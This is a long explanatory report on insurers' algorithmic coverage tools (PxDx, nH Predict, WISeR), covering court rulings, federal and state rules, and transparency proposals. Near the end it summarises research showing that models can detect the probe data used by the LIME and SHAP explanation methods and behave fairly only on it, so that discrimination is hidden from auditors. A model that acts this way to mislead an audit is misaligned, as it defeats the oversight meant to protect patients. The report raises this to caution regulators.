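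He also mentioned a remedy the plaintiffs had not requested. A court can sometimes order an administrator that used the wrong standard to decide the claim again. That would suit patients who say nobody considered their case, because they would have to prove in court only that the care might have been covered, rather than that it was.

Kisting-Leung, Thornhill and Bredlow lost their other claims for lack of standing. Standing requires that a plaintiff's injury come from the conduct she is suing over. A wrongful denial is an injury, but a patient can challenge PxDx over it only if PxDx played a part in the denial. Cigna submitted a sworn declaration from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, who said that PxDx had played no part in the denials behind these claims.

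Kessel said that after a PxDx denial, Cigna sends the patient and the doctor a separate letter that lists the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. She found no such letters for these three women and concluded that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. The plaintiffs objected that she hedged elsewhere with words like "typically", but they had no evidence of their own, and Drozd found no genuine dispute.

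Kessel may well be right. Cigna had rejected Bredlow's claim because a procedure code was "missing or invalid", which does not sound like a PxDx denial, and Kisting-Leung says she learned of her denial in a letter from "radiology". But if, as the plaintiffs claimed, Cigna routinely hides its use of PxDx, a missing letter would prove little. They could not test the declaration without Cigna's records or a chance to question Kessel. Plaintiffs can ask for either before a judge rules on such evidence, but the order does not mention any request.

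Rentsch had unusually good evidence that Cigna had used PxDx to review his claim, because a denial letter it sent him in 2016 mentioned the system. But he sued more than five years after a final denial in February 2018. His plan allowed three years to sue for benefits, and California law allowed four for the other claim. Drozd would not extend either limit because Cigna had told Rentsch about PxDx in the letter. The fiduciary claim survived because ERISA's three-year limit for it starts only when a person actually knows of the breach, and Rentsch says he did not understand what Cigna was doing until he read ProPublica's article in March 2023. The letter also complicates the claim that Cigna keeps PxDx secret, since Cigna named it in writing to at least one patient.

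### A medical director who "pushes the button"

Cigna did not contest the standing of Dababneh, Rentsch or Abbas, so Drozd considered whether Cigna's use of PxDx had violated their plans. According to the complaint, Cigna promises in its policies that decisions on medical necessity will be made "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that it had kept this promise, because the plaintiffs themselves allege that doctors use PxDx to deny claims.

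Drozd rejected the argument. He wrote that Cigna could not read the plan's terms to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", even if the plan gave it wide freedom to interpret them. His ruling supports the view that a signature alone does not fulfill a promise that a doctor will decide. It does not settle what UnitedHealth's promise means, because he was applying ERISA and had to assume that the allegations were true. It also leaves open how much thought a doctor must give to a claim when the coverage policy is simple and the code plainly doesn't match.

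The reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim mattered more to the California claim. Cigna again said that its doctors review and decide. Drozd answered that a doctor who spends so little time on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. He did not have to consider how ProPublica had calculated the figure or whether it was accurate.

Drozd then had to decide whether ERISA displaced the California rule. ERISA overrides state laws that relate to employer plans, except those that regulate insurance. To qualify for the exception, a law must be aimed at insurers and must affect the bargain between them and the people they cover. Drozd found that the California rule does both, because Californians may no longer buy a cheaper policy that lets something other than a health professional judge medical need.

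The exception does not generally help members of self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna funds Dababneh's plan, and her claim could fail if that is wrong. ERISA can separately bar a state claim that adds to the remedies ERISA provides, but Cigna did not raise that argument, so Drozd did not decide it.

### Two plaintiffs left

The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint, although Drozd had given them permission. In August 2026 Abbas left the case by agreement. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Minute Order* (2026) removes only Abbas, although Georgetown Law lists it as an "order of dismissal", which makes it sound as if the suit had ended. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) behind the order preserves the claims of "the two remaining named plaintiffs", Dababneh and Rentsch. Since Rentsch has only his fiduciary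 claim, the California claim now depends on Dababneh alone.

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It also says the suit cannot be a class action, because each test has its own policy, some patients appealed, and patients who saw doctors in Cigna's network should not have received a bill. The last objection is a strong argument against repaying money to the whole class, but a weaker one against an order to change the process.

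The evidence is now far more extensive than the press reports that started the case. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages by August 24, 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and lawyers had questioned at least seven of its witnesses under oath. The two sides asked the court for deadlines of October 29 for the plaintiffs' class certification motion and January 11, 2027 for Cigna's response. Trial was still set for November 30, 2027.

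The plaintiffs share much of this evidence with another group of patients, who sued Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut in November 2023. Their suit, Snyder v. Cigna, also relies on ERISA and state unfair-competition law. In March 2024, Cigna asked the court to dismiss the suit, calling the article behind it "misleading", according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). Discovery in Snyder began that month, a year before Drozd's ruling. The lawyers have since agreed that each Cigna witness will testify only once for both cases, so useful testimony in one should help the other.

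### What a patient can know before she sues

A judge must dismiss a complaint that lacks enough facts to make its accusation plausible, and the plaintiff then normally never reaches discovery. The rule protects companies from expensive searches based on a guess. But often only the insurer's records show whether it ran a particular tool on a particular patient, so the patient may need discovery to get the facts her complaint must already contain.

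A patient who knew only that Cigna had refused to pay would often be wrong to blame PxDx. Suppose, for illustration, that Cigna denies 10% of its roughly 155 million medical claims a year. PxDx, at about 1.8 million denials a year, would then account for about 12% of Cigna's denials.

Proving that an algorithm was used became a problem early in the Cigna suit. The suit began with two plaintiffs, Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, neither of whom is still part of it. Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Smiley had dropped out by October 2023. Cigna said at the time that the suit wrongly assumed every claim goes through PxDx, and that only a small subset of services does.

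The plaintiffs in all these suits started from press investigations. Without ProPublica's and STAT's reporting, few patients would have heard of PxDx or nH Predict. Reporters can show that a company has a practice, but rarely what happened to the person who later sues. Published figures can also fit a case badly. The Cigna complaint says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure from KFF's study of Affordable Care Act Marketplace plans. Cigna's own estimate of the appeal rate for PxDx denials was 5%.

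A standard letter can show that an insurer's practice affected a particular patient. If PxDx denials always produce the letter that Kessel described, a patient who kept that letter has good evidence, and one who never received it has reason to hesitate before suing. Medicare Advantage patients have no equivalent, because the notices that end their coverage need not mention nH Predict. The Humana plaintiffs also say that staff refused patients' requests for their nH Predict reports.

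An average review time can undercut an insurer's claim of individual review for all its patients at once, as Cigna's 1.2 seconds does if the figure is accurate. A patient challenging the use of nH Predict would want to show that her coverage ended on or near the day the model predicted, but she can't do that without the prediction. Merkley's repeated denials are suspicious even without it, though they suggest a problem with naviHealth's review practices more than with its software.

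Former employees can supply some of the missing evidence. They know how managers told staff to use a tool, and a plaintiff's lawyer can find them without a court's permission. They are unlikely to remember one patient among hundreds, so their evidence is most useful for claims about a general practice, such as the overpayment theory against Humana.

None of these methods helps much once an insurer swears that it did not use the tool on a particular person. Cigna's declaration removed three plaintiffs from the claims about PxDx, and Humana says it can show the same for at least one of its five plaintiffs. An insurer that knows which patients its software affected can get the other plaintiffs removed one by one. It is entitled to do so, because a patient whom the software never affected should not win a suit about it, but it is unfair that she could not have checked whether it affected her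 before she sued.

### The Labor Department's case

The Labor Department does not have this problem, because it enforces ERISA and can demand a company's records before deciding whether to sue. In July 2023, a week after patients first sued Cigna, the department sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that administers self-funded employer plans. It alleged that UMR had denied claims for emergency care based on diagnosis codes, and claims for urine drug tests in bulk, without considering whether each patient had needed the care. The case ended in a compensation fund, which the private plaintiffs suing Humana and Cigna have not obtained.

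The department's theory was also easier to prove. The department alleged that UMR had not reviewed claims individually, and it did not have to show that UMR used artificial intelligence or that a model had influenced a doctor. Whether a program, a printed list or a clerk rejected the claims made no difference. Private plaintiffs could describe PxDx in the same way, and Drozd's reasoning about the button would support them. The approach would work less well against nH Predict, because UnitedHealth and Humana both say a physician reviewed each case, and the dispute is over what influenced the decision.

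## What federal and state rules now require of insurers

American law allows health insurers to use predictive software when they review care. Most rules written since 2023 limit what an insurer can base a denial on and who can issue it, and few set standards for the software. Medicare Advantage has the most specific federal guidance, while no federal rule for self-funded employer plans mentions AI.

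### A predicted length of stay under Medicare's rules

CMS issued the main federal rule in April 2023. It took effect on January 1, 2024, too late for Frances Walter or Gene Lokken. The paragraph on medical necessity in eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, the government's online edition of the regulation, requires insurers to apply Medicare's coverage criteria and consider the patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes, but it does not mention algorithms. Insurers may add their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and they must publish those criteria with the supporting evidence.

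Insurers then asked whether they could still use algorithms. CMS answered in a February 6, 2024 memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. Insurers may use software to help make a coverage decision, but they are responsible for making sure that the decision follows the rules. An algorithm breaks the rules if it determines coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own records. Software also must not apply unpublished criteria or change the published ones over time. A physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review any denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

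One of CMS's examples closely resembles the dispute over nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, but "that prediction alone" cannot be the basis for ending coverage. The insurer can end coverage only if the patient no longer meets the criteria at the time it ends, and it must reassess her before sending the notice.

The table applies this guidance to the 80-year-old woman with the broken hip, for whom a model has predicted 17 days of care.

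| What the insurer does | Does it comply? |
|---|---|
| Plans her discharge around day 17 | Yes |
| Uses the forecast to schedule a review on day 15 | Apparently, since CMS did not restrict this |
| Reassesses her, finds she no longer needs daily skilled care, and has a physician review the denial | Yes |
| Ends coverage because day 17 has arrived | No, because it relied on the forecast alone |
| Finds she still needs daily therapy, but ends coverage because similar patients had left by then | No, because she still meets the criteria |
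| Ends coverage on day 17 using an assessment from day 5 | Probably not, because her condition may have changed |

An insurer could cite the word "alone" and claim that it weighed the forecast together with something else, but the rest of the passage leaves little room for that defense. If only a new assessment can establish that the patient no longer qualifies, a forecast adds nothing to the legal case for ending her coverage. But CMS did not specify who must reassess her or how thoroughly, so a coordinator who skimmed the therapist's notes might claim to have reassessed her.

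CMS also left insurers largely free to choose which cases to review and when, and confirmed this for hospital admissions in the same memo. A forecast that sets review dates, or an approval threshold like EviCore's, therefore appears lawful as long as each decision that follows is correct. The memo also doesn't prohibit performance targets such as naviHealth's 1% margin.

The guidance is stricter about admissions. If a hospital doctor orders a stay in a nursing facility and the patient meets Medicare's criteria for it, the insurer may not deny the stay or send the patient to a cheaper setting.

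### Audits and fines

CMS can respond to violations with warnings, corrective action plans, fines and enrollment freezes. Enforcement depends largely on CMS because Judge Tunheim held in the UnitedHealth case that Medicare law displaces patients' state-law claims about how an insurer evaluates care.

In 2024, CMS audited 36 companies, whose plans covered 87.6% of Medicare Advantage members. According to CMS's *2024 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*, the companies "generally adhered" to Medicare's national and local coverage policies and had appropriate physicians oversee denials. The auditors also found reviewers who had overlooked clinical information that supported approval, and denials that a system had issued by mistake. CMS cautioned against drawing conclusions from the first year's results.

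CMS lists six of the new requirements it checked, and none concerns algorithms. It had planned for physicians to re-examine denied requests. This is a sensible way to find wrongful denials, because an auditor who finds that a patient still qualified for care does not have to prove that a model was involved.

In June 2024, six months after the rule took effect, the reversal rate for appealed nursing facility denials was 95%. That rate is hard to reconcile with general compliance, although CMS examined different cases. HHS OIG recommended that CMS fix whatever was going wrong in the initial reviews. CMS neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation.

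CMS's fines have been small, and none of the 28 from 2024 and 2025 referrals punished an insurer for refusing hospital, nursing or other medical care as unnecessary. The 14 fines from 2024 referrals totaled $2.9 million, including $2 million for Centene after a financial audit. Most of the violations involved overcharging patients, and the rest involved prescription drugs. A dispute over a government contract then reduced the number of audits in 2025. The 14 fines from that year's referrals totaled $1.54 million, according to CMS's *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*. UnitedHealth's fine was $48,869, roughly what traditional Medicare pays for three average nursing facility stays.

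Even these amounts are high by past standards. Healthcare Dive (2025) calculated that fines on Medicare plans totaled less than $2 million from 2021 through 2024. That total doesn't include actions CMS can take without a fine, such as requiring a corrective action plan.

In the 2025 report, CMS advised insurers to give reviewers complete records so that they do not deny necessary care "based only on abbreviated summaries of medical records". The advice doesn't mention newer AI tools, but a language model's summary of a patient's chart would fit that description.

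### Bias, reasons and published figures

In its February 2024 memo, CMS said that before using a tool, insurers should make sure it does not create or worsen bias. The memo also reminded them that the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination based on race, national origin, sex, age or disability. Later that year, CMS proposed regulations on bias in Medicare Advantage insurers' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them, according to KFF. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but the bias check is only advice, so an insurer that skips it may not be breaking a rule.

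Another federal rule, identified in CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions* as the January 2024 Interoperability and Prior Authorization Final Rule, sets disclosure requirements for Medicare Advantage and several other types of publicly funded or subsidized plan. Since 2026, these plans have had to give a specific reason when they refuse a prior authorization request, and to publish yearly figures on approvals, denials and appeals.

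Insurers can give a specific reason for a denial and publish the required figures without revealing that they used a model. For example, "You do not need skilled therapy every day" is a specific reason, whether or not a model's forecast prompted the review. The published figures combine all services, so another surge in nursing facility denials like UnitedHealthcare's could go unnoticed. Some plans also made the figures hard to find or understand, according to the American Medical Association, which welcomed stricter federal guidance in August 2026. The 2024 rule does not cover drugs, but CMS (2026) proposed a rule for them in April.

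### What state laws require

Most state laws on AI in coverage decisions build on older rules for utilization review. According to PYMNTS, seven states passed laws on AI in health care in 2026, mainly about prior authorization.

The most common requirement is that a person make the decision to deny care. In Illinois, only a "clinical peer" may deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and the insurer may not rely solely on an "algorithmic automated process". The word "solely" is weak, because almost any human step would satisfy it. The clinical peer requirement is stronger, since a court can examine what that person did. The phrase "algorithmic automated process" seems broad enough to include a fixed rule like PxDx. Colorado's HB 1139, passed in 2026, requires a licensed clinician to review each medical-necessity denial personally before it takes effect.

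Other laws require insurers to consider the individual patient. Under Alabama's SB 63, in force since October 1, 2026, an insurer that uses AI for prior authorization must base its decision on the patient's clinical history and circumstances. Colorado requires decisions to rest on individual history "rather than group data", as PYMNTS puts it. The more workable reading is that a model may use group data but the decision must rest on facts about the patient, since all statistical models learn from groups and a literal reading could rule them out. It is unclear whether a model like nH Predict, which compares a patient with others, would meet that requirement.

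States differ in what insurers must tell patients about their use of AI. Under Utah's law, an insurer might only have to tell all its members that it uses AI in utilization review, without telling a patient whether it used AI on her request. Alabama requires disclosure whenever an insurer uses AI in a review, which is closer to what a patient would want to know.

California's SB 1120 requires insurers to assess and revise their AI tools periodically for maximum accuracy and reliability. Choosing what to measure accuracy against is difficult. If an insurer uses its own staff's decisions, as CVS did when it tested a model, a tool that reproduces the staff's wrongful denials will look accurate. Independent clinicians' judgments would be a better standard but cost more to obtain.

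The Texas insurance commissioner's right to inspect automated review systems may be the most powerful of these provisions, because it covers the inner workings that the court in the UnitedHealth case let the company withhold. But it has an effect only if the commissioner uses it, and it does not give patients a copy of the findings.

Washington State's SB 5395, in force since June 11, 2026, requires insurers to tell the state commissioner what share of their prior authorization denials involved AI. That share will depend on what counts as involvement. Suppose a tool approves 700 of 1,000 requests and sends the other 300 to reviewers, who deny 80. An insurer might report that AI was involved in none of the denials, because people made them all, or in all 80, because the tool sent those requests to review. Unless the state settles on one definition, one insurer could report 0% and another 100%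 even if their systems are identical.

Several states also regulate bias and privacy. Washington requires insurers to apply AI tools "fairly and equitably", and Maryland restricts the use of patients' data beyond its intended purpose.

Many state regulators have relied on existing law to oversee insurers' use of AI. By April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on a model bulletin adopted in 2023 by the NAIC, the state regulators' organisation. Under the bulletin, which covers every kind of state-regulated insurance, regulators expect insurers to keep written policies on AI and control its risks. They may also ask how insurers or their vendors developed, tested and use a model. The bulletin mostly explains how older laws on unfair practices and discrimination apply to AI, so its force depends on those laws.

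There is little evidence of enforcement yet. KFF's May 2026 review of the state laws mentions no fine or court order under any of them, though the new laws in Alabama and Washington took effect after the review came out. The clearest test so far came from private plaintiffs in the Cigna case, where Judge Drozd let a patient sue over California's rule on who may deny care.

### Patients and denials these laws miss

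A person's plan determines which of these rules she can rely on.

| Type of plan | Federal rules | State laws on AI in coverage decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | The 2023 rule and 2024 memo | Largely displaced by Medicare law |
| Self-funded employer plan | "Full and fair" review, with no guidance on AI | Probably displaced by ERISA |
| State-regulated insurance | General standards for claims and appeals | Apply |
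| Medicaid managed care | "An individual" with suitable expertise must decide to deny care | States can add requirements through their contracts |

The largest gap is in employer coverage, where KFF expects ERISA to keep state AI laws from applying to self-funded plans. Two workers in Colorado whose cards name the same insurer could therefore have different rights. A clinician must personally review a denial if the worker's employer buys insurance, but that state requirement probably does not apply if the employer pays claims itself. ERISA's fiduciary duties might offer some protection, but KFF notes that employees have had little success suing employers over health plans on that basis.

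Almost all these laws concern medical necessity, so they may not cover a claim refused for an administrative reason, even if software made the decision alone. This gives insurers an incentive to classify denials as administrative. Cigna told Nick van Terheyden that his vitamin D test was "not medically necessary", a reason that would bring a denial under most of these laws. If an insurer instead said that the diagnosis code was not on its list, it could argue that the denial was administrative and the laws did not apply.

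A human-review rule also has limited effect if a reviewer can satisfy it just by signing. Drozd's ruling suggests that a signature is not enough, but courts elsewhere need not agree. Colorado's requirement of personal review is harder to evade, though a doctor could still spend only a minute on each file, because a duty to review does not specify how long the review must take.

### The insurers' 2025 pledge

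In 2025, many private insurers voluntarily pledged to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials involving clinical questions, to require authorization for fewer services by 2026, and to standardize electronic requests by 2027. The pledge could cover some patients whom state laws do not, because the same companies often administer self-funded plans.

The pledge came with a threat from Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, who told insurers, "If you don't do it yourselves, then we're going to do it for you," Undark reported. According to a later industry survey, prior authorization requests fell by 11% between June 2025 and April 2026, but it is unknown whether the denial rate also fell.

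Patients could be just as likely to be refused care even if insurers require fewer authorizations. If an insurer denies 77 of 1,000 requests, then stops requiring authorization for 110 that it would have approved anyway, doctors have less paperwork, but the insurer still refuses 77 patients. To judge the pledge, regulators would need the number of denials per member and some check on whether the denials were correct. A patient whose insurer broke the promise of human review would also need a law or contract to enforce it.

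### The push to override state laws

The Trump administration wants Congress to replace many state AI laws with national standards. Republicans in Congress tried to include a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget law, but failed. In July 2025, the administration recommended withholding AI-related federal funds from states with "burdensome" rules. In December 2025, the president signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to win in court.

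The administration's 2026 proposal, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, recommends that Congress preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave states free to enforce general laws that prevent fraud and protect consumers. It makes no recommendation on health insurance. When KFF reviewed the proposal in May 2026, Congress had not enacted it, and it was still unclear how much state consumer protection a federal law could or would displace.

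Supporters of a single national rule argue that conflicting state requirements slow American companies. The complaint has some basis in health insurance, where an insurer operating in Illinois, Utah and Washington has to follow three definitions and three sets of duties for what may be one piece of software. KFF adds that a single standard could be simpler for the public to understand. It could also cover self-funded plans, which states cannot regulate.

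Opponents can point out that the administration favors light regulation, so Congress might remove state protections and put little in their place. States have also regulated insurance for far longer than they have regulated AI. ERISA is another reason for caution, because courts are still working out which state drug-benefit laws apply to self-funded plans, and patients meanwhile do not know what protection they have.

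Congress could set a uniform national minimum for insurers' use of AI without removing stronger state laws, as the Affordable Care Act did for appeals in private insurance. This would help workers in self-funded plans and leave Colorado patients' existing protections in place. The framework instead leans towards limiting what states may do. If Congress adopts it, whether a law like Illinois's survives will depend largely on whether it counts as an AI law or an ordinary insurance law. A requirement that a clinician make the decision would probably be easier to defend as insurance law than a requirement to test or inspect software.

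### WISeR, the government's own trial

CMS limits how private Medicare insurers use algorithms, but it is also paying technology companies to review care in traditional Medicare. Its trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and is due to run through 2031. It applies to 13 services, including spinal epidurals, skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis.

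CMS chose services that are usually elective, have public coverage criteria and have prompted reports of fraud or overuse. It left out emergency care. A doctor can ask for approval first, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. The second option avoids delaying treatment, but *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* warns that a practice waiting too long for payment may ask patients for deposits or stop offering the service.

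Each state has one vendor. In Texas, it is Cohere, whose software at least one private insurer also uses. The vendors receive a share of the money Medicare saves. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim".

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that CMS believes its way of paying vendors gives them no incentive to deny care wrongly, because it rewards them for getting the decision right the first time. A clinician must review every denial, and a vendor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Inaccurate or slow decisions can lower its pay further. CMS can also withhold payment, require a corrective action plan or remove the vendor.

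Low quality scores, however, cut a vendor's payments by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for records of the trial. Suppose a vendor earns $100 for each refused request that Medicare never pays, or $100,000 for 1,000 of them. If it becomes stricter and reaches 1,200, it earns $108,000 even after losing 10% for poor quality. Successful appeals would reduce that gain, but only for patients who appeal. The threat of removal probably restrains vendors more than the quality score does.

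*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of harm to patients, based on about 1,000 pages of records that EFF obtained. Two of the six vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Washington's vendor Virtix, denied more requests than it approved, and CMS required it to submit a corrective action plan. Between January and March, CMS wrote to four vendors about problems that included backlogs and questionable patterns of denials.

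Those letters are partly to CMS's credit, since it noticed the problems within weeks. High denial rates also do not prove that the denials were wrong, because CMS had chosen services it considered prone to misuse, and doctors new to the process may have sent incomplete requests.

Data from Texas give a better clue about errors at the first stage. Initial approvals covered about 62% of requests there, and physician review of the rest raised the total to 84%, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first, so the first stage had held up many patients whose care qualified. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that stage was software because, as KFF notes, they have little information about how the vendors' tools work.

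Delays can burden patients even when approval follows. Tahir describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle rancher who drives two and a half hours each way for epidurals to treat his back pain. In February, he arrived to learn that he needed prior approval. He had to return about a month later for the injection, and the two trips took ten hours of driving. If Medicare counted only approvals and denials, it would record his case as an approval and miss the delay.

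CMS has since allowed doctors with an average approval rate of at least 80% to skip the process for a year, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026). Other doctors' patients still face the full review.

Congressional opposition to the trial has come mostly from Democrats. *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, from Senator Cantwell's office, reports longer waits at hospitals in Washington State, using data from the state hospital association, which has its own interest in prompt payment. Representative DelBene's office (2026) asked CMS in a June letter for each state's approvals, denials, appeals and waiting times. A House committee took a step toward blocking the trial the same month (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). On July 16, the Senate voted along party lines to defeat a Democratic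 attempt to end it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

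## Proposals to make the tools open to examination

Medicare's rules bar insurers from ending coverage just because a predicted stay has run out, but they don't require insurers to show anyone the prediction. Many doctors, lawyers and researchers want insurers to reveal more. Their proposals differ in what insurers would disclose and to whom, so they address different reasons the tools are opaque.

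| Proposal | Who would learn what | Opacity it reduces | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice about the model | The patient and her doctor learn what a tool predicted and from which facts | Non-disclosure, some secrecy | How well the tool works in general |
| Interpretable model | Anyone who has the model can trace a result | Complexity | Everything, if the insurer keeps the model secret |
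| Post-hoc explanation | The reader gets an estimate of what each fact contributed | Complexity, in part | Whatever the explanation gets wrong |
| Audits and figures for each tool | Regulators, and sometimes the public, learn how the tool performs | Secrecy | The reasons for one patient's result |
| Review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The agency sees the design and test results | Secrecy | How the insurer's staff use the tool |

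### A notice for a predicted stay of 18 days

In a list of priorities for AMIA, a professional association for people who work with health data, Kannry, Koski and Toscos (2026) call on insurers to disclose their use of AI in prior authorization, including how they determine medical necessity. Mello and colleagues report that only half of insurers have a process for deciding when to tell patients about AI.

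A notice that said only "we used AI" would do little to help the 80-year-old woman with the broken hip. Suppose a model matches her with 200 past patients whose stays had the same 18-day average and a similar spread to those of the ten patients in the earlier example. A more useful notice might look like this.

| Part of the notice | Invented entry | What she or her doctor could do with it |
|---|---|---|
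| Use of a tool | "We used a model to estimate your stay and choose the date of our review." | Ask why the review is happening now |
| Result | "The estimate is 18 days, the average for 200 similar patients. Their stays ranged from 8 to 37 days, and 80 of them stayed longer than 18." | Argue that she is more like the 80 |
| Main inputs | "You had surgery for a broken hip, live alone and need one person's help to stand." | Point out that she needs two people's help |
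| What would change it | "If you needed two people's help, the estimate would be 22 days." | See that the mistake matters |
| What decides coverage | "We will pay for as long as you need skilled care every day, whatever the estimate." | Hold the insurer to the criterion |

The estimate also needs updating as the stay goes on. By day 18, 120 of the 200 patients had gone home, and the other 80 stayed an average of 26 days. If she is still in the facility on day 18, the records suggest she will stay about eight more days. A notice that repeated the original figure would mislead her.

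NaviHealth could probably produce such a notice without much new work, because nH Predict already compares patients. Doctors were also supposed to get similar information about predictive tools in their own software. *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*, an article on health data law, describes a Biden-era federal rule that requires certified health record systems to let users find out whether a predictive tool draws on a patient's demographic details or social circumstances. The rule leaves doctors to judge what that means for a patient. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* goes further and proposes a log in which patients could read the basis for any decision an algorithm influenced.

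Insurers can object that these details are trade secrets. The objection is weak for a single notice, which would not contain the code, the database or the formula, but stronger for thousands, because a nursing home chain that collected them could work out how the model responds to each answer. A home paid by the day might then record "two people" whenever it could. Insurers already complain that documentation software encourages hospitals and doctors to exaggerate, according to Becker's Payer Issues.

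But nursing homes have the same temptation to game the coverage criterion, which is already public, and an insurer can check their answers against the therapist's notes. UnitedHealth maintains that the forecast plays no part in coverage decisions. If so, a nursing home could gain little from gaming it except a later review.

### Models simple enough to follow

The notice would be easier to write and check if the insurer used an interpretable model. One of the simplest kinds is a points model, which adds a fixed number of days for each relevant fact.

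| Fact | Days to add | What the coordinator entered |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery for a broken hip | 10 | 10 |
| Needs help to stand | 4 for one person, 8 for two | 4 |
| Lives alone | 4 | 4 |
| Has a wound that needs a nurse every day | 5 | 0 |
| Estimate | | 18 |

If she does have such a wound, her doctor can see that the coordinator left it out and that the estimate should be 23 days. A small decision tree is just as easy to examine. The coordinator answers a few questions in order, such as whether the patient can stand alone and, if not, whether anyone is at home to help. The estimate might be 10 days if she can stand alone, 14 if she can't but has help at home, and 18 if she can't and has no help.

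The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She reasons that if a simple explanation matched a complex model in every case, nobody would need the complex model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it can't tell whether their own case is one of them.

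Rudin also disputes the common assumption that simple models predict less well than complex ones. When the data are meaningful facts such as age and diagnosis, the difference is often small. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use. NaviHealth could check whether the same is true of nursing home stays by fitting a points model to its six million records and publishing that model's errors alongside those of its own tool.

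The best objection is that some coverage decisions don't reduce to a few points. Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023), in *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, think readable rules are good enough for simple requests, such as a costly drug that a patient may have only after cheaper ones have failed. They think such rules work poorly for complex cases, because it can be hard to write a rule that captures the timing of events, how well earlier treatment worked, or whether a patient's results are improving or worsening.

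Lenert and colleagues propose instead to train a complex model to reproduce the judgments of expert panels that include patients' representatives. The model would explain its outputs, and a public body would certify it only after testing it on cases that leading clinicians had judged. They did not build or test such a system. The proposal's most valuable feature is its use of independent judgments of what patients needed, because the model would not learn from an insurer's past mistakes or from stays that ended because the money ran out. However, Humana's reviewers split four to three on a single request, so the panels would have to be large enough to settle such disagreements.

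### How an explanation can mislead

Insurers that keep a complex model could add a post-hoc explanation. One of the most widely used methods relies on Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. The explanation method similarly divides a model's prediction among the facts that went into it.

Suppose a complex model predicts 10 days for a patient who can stand without help and has someone at home. It predicts 12 days if she lives alone, 14 if she needs help to stand, and 18 if both are true. Both are true of the woman with the broken hip, so the method has to divide the eight extra days between the two facts. The number of days each fact adds depends on which is considered first, so the method averages over both orders.

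| Order | Living alone adds | Needing help to stand adds |
|---|---|---|
| Living alone first | 2 days (10 to 12) | 6 days (12 to 18) |
| Needing help first | 4 days (14 to 18) | 4 days (10 to 14) |
| Average, the Shapley value | 3 days | 5 days |

The two values add up to eight, as they should. But if her daughter moved in, the estimate would fall to 14, not the 15 she would expect after hearing from her insurer that living alone added three days. If she learned to stand unaided, it would fall by six days rather than five. The method divides the prediction fairly, but it doesn't show what would change the result, which is what a patient contesting a forecast most needs to know. With the points model, a fact's share of the prediction would match the effect of changing it, because each fact always adds the same number of days.

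The values also depend on the patient chosen for comparison. In the example, the comparison patient can stand alone and has help at home. If the insurer instead compared her with someone who can stand alone but lives alone, living alone would contribute nothing and needing help to stand would contribute six days. The model and its forecast would not change, so an insurer could choose the comparison that suited it.

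A company could also deliberately design a model to mislead the method. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), by Slack and colleagues, demonstrated this with two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, the second of which estimates Shapley values. Both test a model on artificial records that rarely resemble real people. The researchers built models that discriminated by race on real records but detected the artificial ones and did not discriminate on them, so the explanations often pointed to a harmless fact instead of race. There is no evidence that any insurer has done this, but a regulator can't treat an explanation that shows no discrimination as proof that a model is fair.

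Neither remedy addresses the best-documented problem with nH Predict and PxDx, which is secrecy rather than complexity. A points model would be just as opaque to patients if naviHealth kept it secret, and managers could still set coordinators a 1% target based on it.

Simplicity might help most in catching mistakes in the model itself. If a table subtracted three days for patients from poor neighborhoods, any nurse who read it could object, but the same pattern might go unnoticed in a complex model.

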